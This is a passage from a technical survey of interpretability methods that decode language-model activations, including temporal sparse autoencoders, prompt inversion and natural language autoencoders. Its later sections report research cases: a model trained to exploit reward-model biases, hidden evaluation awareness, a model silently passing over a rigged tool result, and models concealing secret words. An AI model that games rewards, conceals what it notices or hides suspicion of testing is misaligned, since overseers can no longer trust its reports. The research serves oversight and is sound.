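| Did training help? | The same architecture with random weights | The target is easier to decode than from an untrained network |
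| Did the layers add anything to the starting vectors? | Random layers, trained starting vectors | The trained layers made the target easier to decode |
| Could the decoder be memorising words? | An arbitrary label for each word | The real labels are easier for this decoder than arbitrary ones |
| Could the best of many scores be luck? | The highest score from each surrogate map | The score is higher than a search through noise would usually find |

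## Reconstructing activations from sparse features over time

Unlike the decoders described so far, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a target chosen in advance, because it reconstructs the activation itself from a few dictionary directions. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, stands for something a person can recognise, such as legal language or the end of a sentence. Running an SAE along a text shows how thousands of features change over the course of the text. Most SAEs are fitted without using the order of the tokens, but three recent methods try to use it.

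### What the loss assumes about time

An SAE reconstructs the activation $x_t$ as $Dz_t$, where $D$ is the dictionary and an encoder $f$ computes the code $z_t$, the amount of each feature. Fitting minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\lVert x_t - D z_t\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t)\Bigr), \qquad z_t = f(x_t)$$

The first term is the squared error and the second is a penalty for using many features. In the simplest version, called a ReLU SAE, the encoder applies a linear map and sets negative results to zero, and $R$ is the sum of the amounts. The columns of $D$ need a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by scaling the code down and the dictionary up. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest amounts at each token. BatchTopK keeps the $nK$ largest amounts across a batch of $n$ tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.

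Lubana and colleagues point out what this loss implies about time. Minimising it is equivalent to finding the most probable codes given the activations, where the penalty acts as a prior, an assumption about the codes before seeing any data:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\bigl(-\lambda R(z_t)\bigr)$$

Because the prior is a product with one factor per token, it treats codes at different positions as independent. The factors are identical, so it also assumes the same sparsity at every position. But as we saw, real activations resemble those at earlier positions and seem to occupy more dimensions as a text goes on.

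The derivation is sound, but a fitted model can reproduce correlations that its prior doesn't assume. Suppose there is one feature, the activation is 3 at ten tokens in a row, and $\lambda = 1$. Minimising $(3 - z)^2 + z$ gives $z = 2.5$ at all ten tokens, so the code is constant even though the prior treats the tokens as independent. More generally, similar activations tend to get similar codes because the encoder computes each code from the activation. Cagnetta and Acevedo's long runs of active features also came from SAEs.

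Only TopK requires every activation to use the same number of features. A ReLU SAE applies the same sparsity penalty to every activation but can use more features for activations that need them, and BatchTopK fixes only the average number of features per activation across a batch.

The prior matters more when several codes fit about equally well. Suppose an SAE may use only one feature per token, and its dictionary has directions at 0° and 45°. An activation at 20° gets the first feature and an activation at 25° gets the second, so their codes share no features even though their cosine similarity is 0.996. Lubana and colleagues prove more generally that if the number of features allowed is smaller than the number of dimensions in which activations vary locally, an SAE with low error must switch features between some nearby activations. A single feature can therefore turn off abruptly while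 the activation hardly changes. A decoder that reads all the features may still be able to recover the information.

### A predicted part and a new part

Temporal Feature Analysis, the alternative that Lubana and colleagues propose, writes the split into predictable and new parts as a sum of two reconstructions from the same dictionary:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

The method computes the two codes in this order:

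1. Multiply every activation up to $t$ by $D^\top$ and set negative values to zero, which gives a preliminary code for each token.
2. Use an attention layer to compare the current token's preliminary code with the earlier ones, and combine the earlier ones with the resulting weights. This gives the predicted code $z_{p,t}$.
3. Subtract $Dz_{p,t}$ from the activation and encode what remains with an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK step. This gives the new code $z_{n,t}$.

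The loss is the squared error of the combined reconstruction plus a sparsity penalty on the new code alone. The independence assumption therefore applies only to the new part, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be wrong even there.

The term "predicted" is slightly inaccurate for $z_{p,t}$. Its content comes from earlier tokens, but the current activation helps choose the weights. A strict forecast would choose them from the earlier activations alone.

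The researchers trained Temporal Feature Analysis and three standard SAEs on middle-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B over one billion tokens of the Pile. On stories, web text and code, Temporal Feature Analysis had a normalised squared error of 0.139 to 0.152, the same range as the BatchTopK SAE. It explained 73% to 79% of the variance, compared with 72% to 79% for the BatchTopK SAE. A version with only the predicted part did much worse, with errors of 0.34 to 0.38.

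The equal scores show that the split reduces accuracy only slightly. They aren't evidence that the split describes the activations better, since the method also has access to earlier tokens and its predicted code can use any number of features. In practice, the predicted codes varied along only about 20 to 30 effective directions, compared with about 400 for the new codes.

### Most of the length, little of the variance

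The two parts contribute very differently to the reconstruction:

| | Predicted part | New part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the length | 74–81% | 20–26% |
| Variance explained by this part alone | 11–17% | 64–66% |

These figures are compatible because a constant adds nothing to variance. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first always 4 and the second either 1 or −1. Let the predicted part be $(4, 0)$ and the new part $(0, \pm 1)$. The predicted part then has 80% of the total length but explains none of the variance. Leaving it out would still give a squared error of 16, compared with 1 for leaving out the new part. In the real data, too, leaving out the predicted part gave the larger error, seven to nine times the error from leaving out the new part.

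The model as written has no constant term, so one of its parts has to supply the average activation common to all texts. A weighted combination of earlier activations can easily do this, so the average may account for some of the predicted part's length.

The share of about 80% is not directly comparable with the 80% from Lubana and colleagues' projection onto preceding tokens, though they say the two agree. The projection figure is a share of variance after centring, and the comparable figure here is 11% to 17%. The methods also differ, because the projection could weight the preceding activations freely.

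### Slow signals and story events

To test whether the predicted part captures slow changes, the researchers took stories of up to 100 tokens and split the activations into low and high frequencies, with about half of the signal in each. The slow half contained fluctuations with periods longer than about 20 tokens. They then used CKA, the similarity measure described earlier, to compare each code with the two halves:

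| Code | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predicted part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The separation is clear, but combining earlier tokens tends to produce slow signals even when the input has none. If we average the last 20 values of a completely random series at every step, neighbouring averages share 19 of their 20 values and correlate at 0.95. We would need to know how a plain moving average of the activations scores before attributing the 0.75 to the learned split.

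To test on text with known events, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories with abrupt changes of event, most under 150 tokens, and label the event boundaries. The researchers checked the labels by eye. In the predicted part, tokens from the same event had much more similar codes than tokens from different events. In the new part and in standard SAEs, the similarity between tokens was generally low.

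Distance could explain some of this. In a story of 100 tokens with five equal events, two tokens from the same event are on average 7 tokens apart, and two from different events are 40 apart. Any code that changes gradually would therefore pass the test, wherever the boundaries were. A fairer test would be whether pairs the same distance apart, for example 10 tokens, are less similar when a boundary falls between them.

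The researchers also tested garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. GPT-5 wrote 50 of these sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The researchers averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object, then compared the averages. They reasoned that both interpretations remain open until the object appears, so the verb's code should resemble the subject's about equally in both kinds of sentence. This held for the predicted part, but the similarities for the other codes changed a lot.

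However, a code that ignores the ambiguity would give the same result, and mixing in earlier tokens makes neighbouring phrases similar in any sentence. The evidence would be more convincing if a decoder could tell from the predicted part after the object whether the ambiguous word was a noun or a verb, in sentences with words it hadn't seen.

The best evidence comes from an intervention. The researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a 500-token random walk between neighbouring words. The leading principal components of the predicted codes clearly showed the grid. Averaging alone could produce some of this, because neighbouring words appear close together in the walk. But when the researchers moved the last token's representation to that of another word, the model's next-token predictions changed as the grid implied for four of the nine target words. The standard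 SAEs gave almost no such control. Two of the four words also responded to a change in the new part. The training loss doesn't involve the model's predictions, so smoothing can't explain this result as easily, but the result is small.

### Features that agree on adjacent tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the ordinary encoder, which sees one activation at a time, and change the loss. They divide the features into a high-level group, containing 20% of them, and a low-level group with the rest. The high-level features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and then all the features reconstruct it together. An additional term encourages the high-level features to agree on adjacent tokens. For pair $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens, it is

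$$-\log \frac{\exp s\bigl(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\bigl(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\bigr)}$$

where $z$ contains only the high-level features and $s$ is cosine similarity. The full loss averages this over the batch and adds the same expression with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. If the features were always constant, every similarity would be 1 and the fraction would be only $1/N$. The features therefore have to agree within a passage and differ between passages.

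The researchers trained these SAEs, with about 16,000 features, on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, they explained 75% of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE, which has the same two groups but no term for adjacent tokens. To measure smoothness, the researchers took each feature's largest jump between adjacent tokens and divided it by the change in the activation, so lower values are smoother:

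| SAE on Gemma 2 2B | All features | High-level | Low-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The features as a whole became hardly any smoother. The extra term mainly sorted slow features into one group and fast ones into the other. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. The ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency power in the high-level group was 0.75, only slightly below the 0.77 for the Matryoshka SAE.

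Next, Bhalla and colleagues fitted probes to the codes of tokens from exam questions. Probes on the Temporal SAE's codes decoded the question's subject and which question a token came from better than probes on the other SAEs' codes, and decoded the token's part of speech about as well. But subject and question identity are the same for every token of a question, so features trained to agree within a passage have an advantage. A probe for question identity also can't be tested on unseen questions, and it can succeed by detecting the constant offset that the activations of a passage share.

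Replacing the contrastive term with a plain penalty on changes between adjacent tokens lowered accuracy in Pythia by 7 percentage points for subject and 10 for question identity. The replacement also produced less smooth features, so the drop doesn't show whether smoothness alone is enough. Matching each token instead with a randomly chosen earlier one, up to about 25 tokens back, raised accuracy by 11 points for question identity and lowered it by 10 for part of speech. The time scale chosen for training partly determines which features the method finds.

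The method also picked up a difference in response length, which the loss was not designed to detect. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains pairs of chatbot responses, with a human judgement of which is better. Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that were more active in the rejected responses. Some were about crime or violence, as expected, but others were about transition words or formal language, and these tracked length. The rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and the preferred ones 38, which anyone can check by counting tokens, without an SAE.

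### One code for a whole chunk

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give up on separate codes for each token. They average the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and encode the average. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ the averages of two neighbouring chunks, they compare three training targets:

- Mean-Chunk reconstructs $\mu_A$ from $\mu_A$.
- Cross-Chunk predicts $\mu_B$ from $\mu_A$, and the reverse.
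- Joint-Chunk does both, using only half of the dictionary for the prediction.

The language model processes the two chunks separately, so attention can't carry information between them. Even so, a dense network with no sparsity limit could predict about 68% of the variance of a neighbouring chunk's average, which shows how much neighbouring chunks of a document have in common.

The researchers trained all three versions on one billion tokens from the Pile, using layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and 65,536 features. They also trained a BatchTopK SAE and their own version of the Temporal SAE. A language model then judged 1,000 random features from each dictionary. A feature passed if the texts that activated it most shared a concept, beyond a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern. About 35% of Mean-Chunk's features passed, compared with about 17% for each of the two token-level SAEs. The Temporal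 SAE showed no advantage over BatchTopK on this test, though the model and some training details differed from the original study's.

Cross-Chunk did best at picking out, from 749 candidates, another chunk of the same document that shared little of the first chunk's wording. It ranked the right chunk in its top five 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the Temporal SAE. Cross-Chunk was trained on a similar task, so some advantage is unsurprising.

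In a more informative test, the researchers looked for a feature that detects backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. They then rewrote the passages to remove cue words such as "wait" while keeping the change of plan. Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the token-level SAEs' features detected less than 5%. The Temporal SAE did best on the original passages, across several kinds of reasoning.

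A chunk-level code has limited resolution for following information through a text. It can indicate that a passage contains backtracking, but it can't identify the token where the backtracking starts.

### Does smoothness count as a discovery?

All three methods favour information that neighbouring tokens or passages share, so finding smooth features afterwards is not, by itself, a discovery about the language model. This objection is stronger for some of the methods than for others.

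Temporal Feature Analysis combines tokens, so its predicted part can be smooth even when the activations contain nothing smooth. A Temporal SAE's encoder takes only one activation at a time, so if its features are smooth on new text, the activations must contain something that changes slowly. This is a modest finding, because a constant offset in each passage could be enough to make the features smooth.

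Several tests could show whether a method finds more than this. The simplest is to average an ordinary SAE's codes over the preceding tokens, with a window chosen to make them as smooth as the new method's features, and repeat the evaluation. If this baseline separates events equally well, the new training method has no advantage for separating events.

Another test joins unrelated texts at random points and measures how soon the features change. A 20-token average takes 20 tokens to lose all trace of the previous text, so a feature that changes completely within two or three tokens cannot be such an average. Bhalla and colleagues examined a few joined texts. The most active features changed clearly at the joins, but some kept firing in the unrelated text that followed. The researchers suggest the model itself may retain the earlier context.

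Refitting the methods after shuffling the activations within each passage would also help. Any result that remains depends on the passage's overall content, not the order of its tokens. Refitting them on a network with random weights would show how much of a result comes from the words and the architecture.

Wang and colleagues' measure of persistence controls for how often a feature is active. They compute the rate at which a feature is active in both of two neighbouring chunks, then subtract the same rate for pairs of chunks taken from different documents. A feature that is always on scores $1 - 1 = 0$. A feature that is on throughout half of the documents and off in the rest scores $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$. The control doesn't remove the advantage of a method trained to predict the neighbouring chunk, and Cross-Chunk had the highest score, as we would expect from its training.

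### When to use features instead of a supervised decoder

If the target is known and labels are available, a supervised decoder on the original activations is usually better. In the tests by Lubana and colleagues, the best reconstructions missed at least a fifth of the variance, and the target could be in the missing part. An SAE may also split one quantity across several features, so that no single feature tracks it well.

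Features are more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. The researcher can find a possible target in them, as happened with response length, then label it and test it on new documents with an ordinary decoder. Features can also show which known concepts change between versions of a model. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses one Temporal SAE to follow reasoning features during reinforcement learning.

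Searching 16,000 features for one that matches a pattern requires the same protection against chance matches as picking the best of many layers.

The best method depends on the time scale of interest. An ordinary SAE is adequate for properties of single words, and a chunk-level SAE suits the topic of a passage. A Temporal SAE or the predicted part of Temporal Feature Analysis may help find events or changes of speaker, but the predicted part does not reliably show exactly when something begins. At the first token of a new event, every earlier token belongs to an old event, so information about that event can appear only in the new part. Temporal Feature Analysis worked best around the middle of the network. At layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, about four-fifths of the way up, the new part came to account for most of the reconstruction during training.

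## Reconstructing text from activations

Researchers have to interpret each feature of a sparse autoencoder, but a decoder that writes English removes that step. They build such decoders either to recover the input (the text the language model had read when it computed the activation) or to describe the state (what the model has computed from that text). These aims are easy to confuse because a decoder that recovers enough of the input can write a plausible description of the state from that text alone.

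### Reading an activation from the inputs that share it

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, decode an activation by looking for other inputs that produce nearly the same one. If all of those inputs have John as their subject and differ in everything else, the activation encodes that the subject is John. For an activation $z^q$, the set of inputs to inspect is

$$B = \{x : D(f(x), z^q) \le \epsilon\}$$

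where $f(x)$ is the activation that input $x$ produces at the same place in the model, $D$ is a measure of distance, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

Suppose a model counts how often a letter occurs before a bar, and its activation has two numbers. The first is the count, and the second is 0.2 if the letter is g and 0 otherwise. For the input "gagbg|g" the activation is (3, 0.2). Dividing each distance by the length of that activation gives:

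| Input | Activation | Distance from (3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| gggab\|g | (3, 0.2) | 0 |
| cabcc\|c | (3, 0) | 0.07 |
| gaggg\|g | (4, 0.2) | 0.33 |

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first two inputs are in the set. They share only the count, so we read the activation as "three". With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the second input drops out, and the reading becomes "three g's". A linear probe could find the letter in either case. InversionView detects only differences that are large compared with the whole activation, and the threshold sets how large they must be.

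The possible inputs are usually too many to list, so Huang and colleagues train a small transformer to reconstruct the input from the activation. They then sample from it with extra randomness, run every sample through the original model, and keep those within the threshold. This check ensures that every input they keep belongs in the set, but the sampler may still miss some kinds of input that belong there. For example, if it never produced inputs with the letter c, we would wrongly conclude that the activation encodes the letter. They look for such gaps by listing all inputs in one case study and by constructing counterexamples manually.

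The method was applied to a real two-layer transformer trained on this counting task. After the first layer's attention step, the activation for an input with three g's was close to those for some inputs with four. After the MLP, only inputs with three g's were within the threshold. In the second layer, at the colon where the model gives its answer, the sampled inputs had the right count but many different letters. The model had largely discarded the letter's identity, which was no longer necessary for the answer.

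A second small model added three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. Just before it wrote the first digit of the answer, its activations encoded the hundreds digits and the carry from the tens, but did not reliably encode the carry from the ones. That carry affects the first digit only when the tens digits add to 9, as in 362 + 439. This gap accounted for all of the model's mistakes. The largest model the researchers tried was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and they examined only a few of its attention heads.

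### When an activation determines its prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that if the threshold is zero, the set contains only the original prompt for almost every transformer. They take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly drawn weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same activation, and the researchers prove that training by gradient descent preserves this.

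They also compared the last activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

One recovery algorithm works from left to right. Once it has the first four tokens, for example, it tries candidates for the fifth, runs the model on each, and stops when the result matches the recorded activation. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. It recovered all 20 tokens of each of 100 prompts from GPT-2 small in 28 seconds on average, whereas trying candidates in random order took over an hour. But it needs the activation at every position. In principle, the last activation alone determines the prompt, but the algorithm's developers leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work.

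The proof also assumes numbers of unlimited precision. GPT-2 small's last activation has 768 coordinates, which hold 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying 1,024 arbitrary tokens from its vocabulary of 50,257 takes about 16,000 bits, so at that precision some sequences of this length must share an activation, though nearly all such sequences are gibberish. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) likewise found no exact collisions in practice, but the worst-case separation between prompts could shrink substantially with longer contexts or very coarse number formats. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical criterion and counts a model as invertible if someone can find a function that inverts it.

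In principle, a language model's activations contain everything about its input, whether or not the model has used it. It is therefore useful to ask what a decoder of limited power can extract.

### From activation to English and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that aims at the state rather than the input. It uses two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a token's vector and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and outputs a vector. Training proceeds as follows:

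1. Record activations from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way up, and scale each to length 1.
2. Have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read the same passages and write down what a language model would need in order to predict the next tokens. Train the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
3. Let the verbaliser write several descriptions of each new activation, and measure how far the reconstructor's output is from the original.
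4. Use reinforcement learning to make the descriptions with smaller errors more likely, and fit the reconstructor to the new descriptions by ordinary regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The score is the $R^2$ from earlier sections, computed over whole vectors. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after step 2 and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. Text can score well without being true or even readable. In early experiments without step 2, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the score rose. A penalty for drifting from the initial writing style also helps keep the descriptions readable.

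The two models could still have developed a private code, so the researchers rewrote the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. The researchers also ran five tests of whether the descriptions contained facts that the activations ought to encode, such as a user's occupation when the context implies it. The descriptions improved on these tests over training for three Claude models, though some gains were small (from 83% to 86% on one test for Claude Opus 4.6). The researchers acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on all five.

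An intervention gave better evidence. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

However, Opus 4.6's descriptions made many false claims about the text, at a rate that stayed roughly the same throughout training. They were more reliable about general themes than about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Deleting true claims from a description raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Bazzani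 and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded accurate statements. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead.

A reconstruction can be good even when the descriptions are entirely false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the score tests only whether a text contains enough information to identify the activation. Suppose the verbaliser writes "king" when the activation encodes a queen and "queen" when it encodes a king, and the reconstructor has learned the swap. The reconstruction would be perfect, and it would still work if the text were translated into French. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges faithfulness one claim at a time.

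The researchers at Anthropic list other limits. The verbaliser is a black box, so nobody can trace a sentence to a part of the activation. Some information may be impossible to put into words. The descriptions also depend on which layer the activations come from. The researchers examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models (the systems that score answers during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. When the activations came from just below the middle of the network, the descriptions connected the model's behaviour with reward models. When they came from two-thirds of the way up, the descriptions often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The computation required is another obstacle. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and each description takes about 500 tokens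 to write.

### Decoders that answer questions

Other text decoders answer questions about an activation. LatentQA trains them on conversations in which an instruction determines the correct answer. For example, if the prompt tells the assistant to talk about quantum mechanics, the decoder has to infer this instruction from activations recorded later in the conversation. Activation oracles add more general training tasks, such as reproducing the surrounding text. Predictive concept decoders first reduce the activation to a small number of learned concepts, so that each answer is based on concepts a researcher can inspect.

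A researcher can ask these decoders directly about a property of interest, but has to think of the question first. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began. Few people would have thought to ask about that. A decoder can also guess an answer from the question itself. When the researchers retrained their verbaliser to answer questions, simple changes in wording shifted its scores by up to 10%, and its output included made-up explanations stated with confidence. Pretraining a decoder to reproduce the preceding tokens often worked about as well as starting from the autoencoder, and took less compute.

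Chalnev independently developed cycle-consistent activation oracles, which use almost the same training loop as natural language autoencoders. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites them as early evidence for the distinction between identifying an activation and describing it. The oracles' descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

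### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

Suppose a text decoder receives the activation at "is" in "The capital of France is" and writes "Paris". The decoder may have read "Paris" from the activation, or it may have read only "capital of France" and filled in the answer from its own training, since it is also a language model. This ambiguity is the main objection to text decoders, and Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested it in several ways in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

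The researchers began with an existing benchmark of factual questions, such as the currency of a country. Llama-3.1-8B was both the model under study and the decoder. They compared a decoder trained on LatentQA with the same base model reading the text. Then they trained a third model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction.

| What the answering model received | Accuracy, averaged over six categories |
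|---|---|
| Activations at all tokens | 0.64 |
| The original text | 0.64 |
| Text reconstructed from the activations | 0.64 |

Success on this benchmark therefore shows only that the activations preserve the text, not whether the decoder worked by recovering it.

In a sharper test, Li and colleagues trained the model under study on biographies of invented people, which the decoder had never seen. The LatentQA decoder got the country right 72% of the time when each person's attributes fitted their name, but only 3% of the time after the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. Its answers then matched the unshuffled facts better than the ones the model had learned, so it was apparently guessing from the names. It got nothing right when the names and attributes were wholly invented.

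The zeros are less conclusive than they look, because the activations may hold little of this information in accessible form. On a larger set of invented people, a linear probe scored only 18% to 38%, depending on the attribute.

Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, so that the decoder had learned the invented facts and the model under study had not. The decoder now gave the "correct" attribute 12% to 45% of the time, although this information was not in the model's activations. Some of these answers may have been correct by chance, since each attribute in the larger set had at most ten possible values.

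Bazzani and Mossing report contrary evidence. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a prose excerpt, or an essay writer's native language. For nearly all of 32 phrasings, the model did better from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions evidently contained something that the model couldn't report from the text. But the verbaliser that writes the descriptions is a retrained copy of Qwen, and it could have learned to draw these inferences itself. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate from the text alone.

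The same question applies to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs of this suspicion in the descriptions for more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote it down. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic made the signs rarer or left them unchanged. That could happen even if the verbaliser recovers the text and infers from it that the model is being tested.

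The researchers also manipulated the model's activations directly. Adding a direction that represents being under test made the signs more frequent, and subtracting it made them rarer. This result is harder to explain away because the prompts stayed the same, though the intervention could also have changed the responses from which the researchers took the activations.

### Competition mathematics without written working

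Math problems can test this objection, because a model that answers at once must do any intermediate steps internally. Other researchers ran this test with public autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B, using about 900 competition problems, most of them for US middle schools. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and stated the problem five times, and the model had to answer immediately. The verbaliser then described the activation at the last position before the answer, and several copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded the description for methods, intermediate values and coherent reasoning.

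Gemma got 15% of the problems right and Llama 18%. A few descriptions were impressive, such as Gemma's for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), which had the right formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. Most contained scattered hints at best. Of 763 descriptions that preceded a wrong answer from Gemma, only two gave a reasonably clear account of the mistake.

In one of those two, the problem was to find the smallest $n$ such that $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. According to the description, the model was looking for a Carmichael number, a kind of composite that passes a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of these. That would explain the error, but Opus 4.7 guessed the same mistake from just the problem and the wrong answer. So the verbaliser might also have recovered only those two things and made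 up the rest.

For Qwen, the reconstructions were on average further from the true activations than a single fixed vector was. The difficulty of the problems, suggested as an explanation in one reply to the study, wasn't the main cause. On 39 of the easier problems that Qwen had solved, only 10 reconstructions beat the fixed vector. A second suggestion was to correct for any error that all the reconstructions shared. With that correction, more than three-quarters beat the fixed vector, so Qwen's descriptions did distinguish one problem from another. But changing the key number within a problem made almost no difference to how well they matched, which makes them of little use as descriptions of a calculation.

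Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test with their own autoencoder for Qwen3-8B on 4,913 problems. A description passed if it named a technique that was plausible for the problem and the model's answer. A verbaliser that had recovered the problem but not the method could also pass. The pass rate rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning and then declined, although the reconstructions kept improving, so a higher reconstruction score does not guarantee more useful descriptions. They suggest that longer training replaces information about the method with information that is more useful for reconstruction.

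### Reading descriptions along a passage

Descriptions are sampled at random, so two descriptions of the same activation may differ. To turn them into a time course, a researcher can choose one claim in advance, such as "the user speaks Russian", and sample perhaps ten descriptions at each chosen position. A judge then marks whether each description includes the claim, without knowing which position it came from. The share of descriptions that include the claim, plotted against position, serves as a reconstruction score.

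Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did a similar analysis of five transcripts in which Opus 4.6 switched languages. They counted how often the verbaliser mentioned the language the model eventually used and how often it mentioned other foreign languages. Mentions of the eventual language were frequent well before the reply, while mentions of the others stayed near zero, so the verbaliser wasn't just prone to mentioning foreign languages. They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, which independently supports the reading.

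The absence of a claim from the descriptions is harder to interpret. In another case, Opus 4.6 correctly calculated 491, received 492 from a rigged calculation tool, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the reported answer, not before it. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. But the verbaliser can miss things. In one evaluation, the model explicitly wrote that it suspected a test, and the descriptions of the neighbouring tokens didn't mention this suspicion.

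Describing the activation at every token takes a lot of compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing instead averaged the activations over a window and described the average. The best window size depended on how many tokens carried the information. In models trained to keep a secret word, the word showed up mainly at the first token of the reply, so averaging diluted it. When a model had made up a fact, every activation in the invented stretch carried some sign of this, so wider windows helped until they extended past that stretch.

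Sampling several descriptions at each position shows how much of a time course is noise. If 3 of 10 descriptions make a claim, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 40% between two positions could easily be chance. Rules that need only one positive description are especially prone to false positives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of 50 descriptions did. With a false-positive rate of 1% per description, that rule would flag about 40% of transcripts without evaluation awareness. When they tested it on ordinary coding sessions, the rule flagged 4%, which corresponds to less than 0.1% per description if the errors are independent.

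Repetition is weaker evidence that a claim is true. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' data, claims that recurred over the last ten tokens of a text were more likely to be correct. But neighbouring activations are similar, so a verbaliser that produces a wrong claim from one will often produce the same claim from the next.

In **a text-only baseline**, a model reads the text up to the same position and answers a question about the same claim. Using the model under study tests whether the descriptions contain anything it can't report when prompted, while using the strongest available model tests whether the activations add anything to what can be inferred from the text. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the effects of prompt changes no better than a baseline given only the transcript.

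Reconstruction scores need such a baseline too. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for descriptions written from the activations at 12 consecutive positions. A description may therefore be able to get much of a good score just by quoting the recent text.

**Swapping activations** tests whether a description depends on the state at all. In the simplest version, the verbaliser gets an activation from another passage, with everything else kept the same. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this with a fixed list of candidate concepts and checks that their ranking changes with the state. Any claim the verbaliser still makes after the swap comes from its own biases. However, the new activation comes from different text, so the test can't distinguish what the model computed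 from what the verbaliser inferred.

It is better to keep the text the same and swap the model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations of an original model from those of versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, then used a verbaliser to describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the fine-tuned models. If both models process the same text and the text doesn't reveal the word, the verbaliser can't have inferred it from the context. The verbaliser should preferably come from the original model, because one copied from the fine-tuned model might have learned the word during fine-tuning.

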